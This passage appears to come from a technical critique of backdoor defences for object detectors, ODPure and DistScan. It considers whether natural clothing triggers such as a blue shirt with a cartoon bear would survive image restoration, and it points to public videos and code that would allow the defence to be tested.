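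The restoration model in *ODPure* may also fail to remove triggers that look natural. Zeng and colleagues expect it to drop the trigger as a sharp, unnatural pattern, but a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear looks ordinary even when used as a trigger. The model was trained on huge numbers of photographs, including plenty of printed shirts, so it may restore this one faithfully.

On the other hand, a trigger with two parts may be easier to break. Strong blur would destroy the bear print long before it removed the blue, and the detector normally finds people in blue when the bear isn't visible. If the restoration model then redrew the print as something else, the detector should find the wearer again.

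Zeng and colleagues partly address realistic triggers by testing a Pokéball, which they describe as a physical-world trigger. The defence worked about as well against it as against the chessboard, except with YOLOv5 on VOC. But the Pokéball was a 15-pixel picture pasted into the image, so it never folded, turned away from the camera or passed into shadow. Clothing triggers are less of a problem for DistScan because it doesn't look for the trigger, although nobody has shown that a shirt backdoor shifts the class frequencies enough to detect.

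The bear-shirt videos and the code for *ODPure* are public, so researchers could test the defence on a filmed trigger without recording new video. At 15 seconds per frame, processing all 11,800 frames would take one graphics card about two days.
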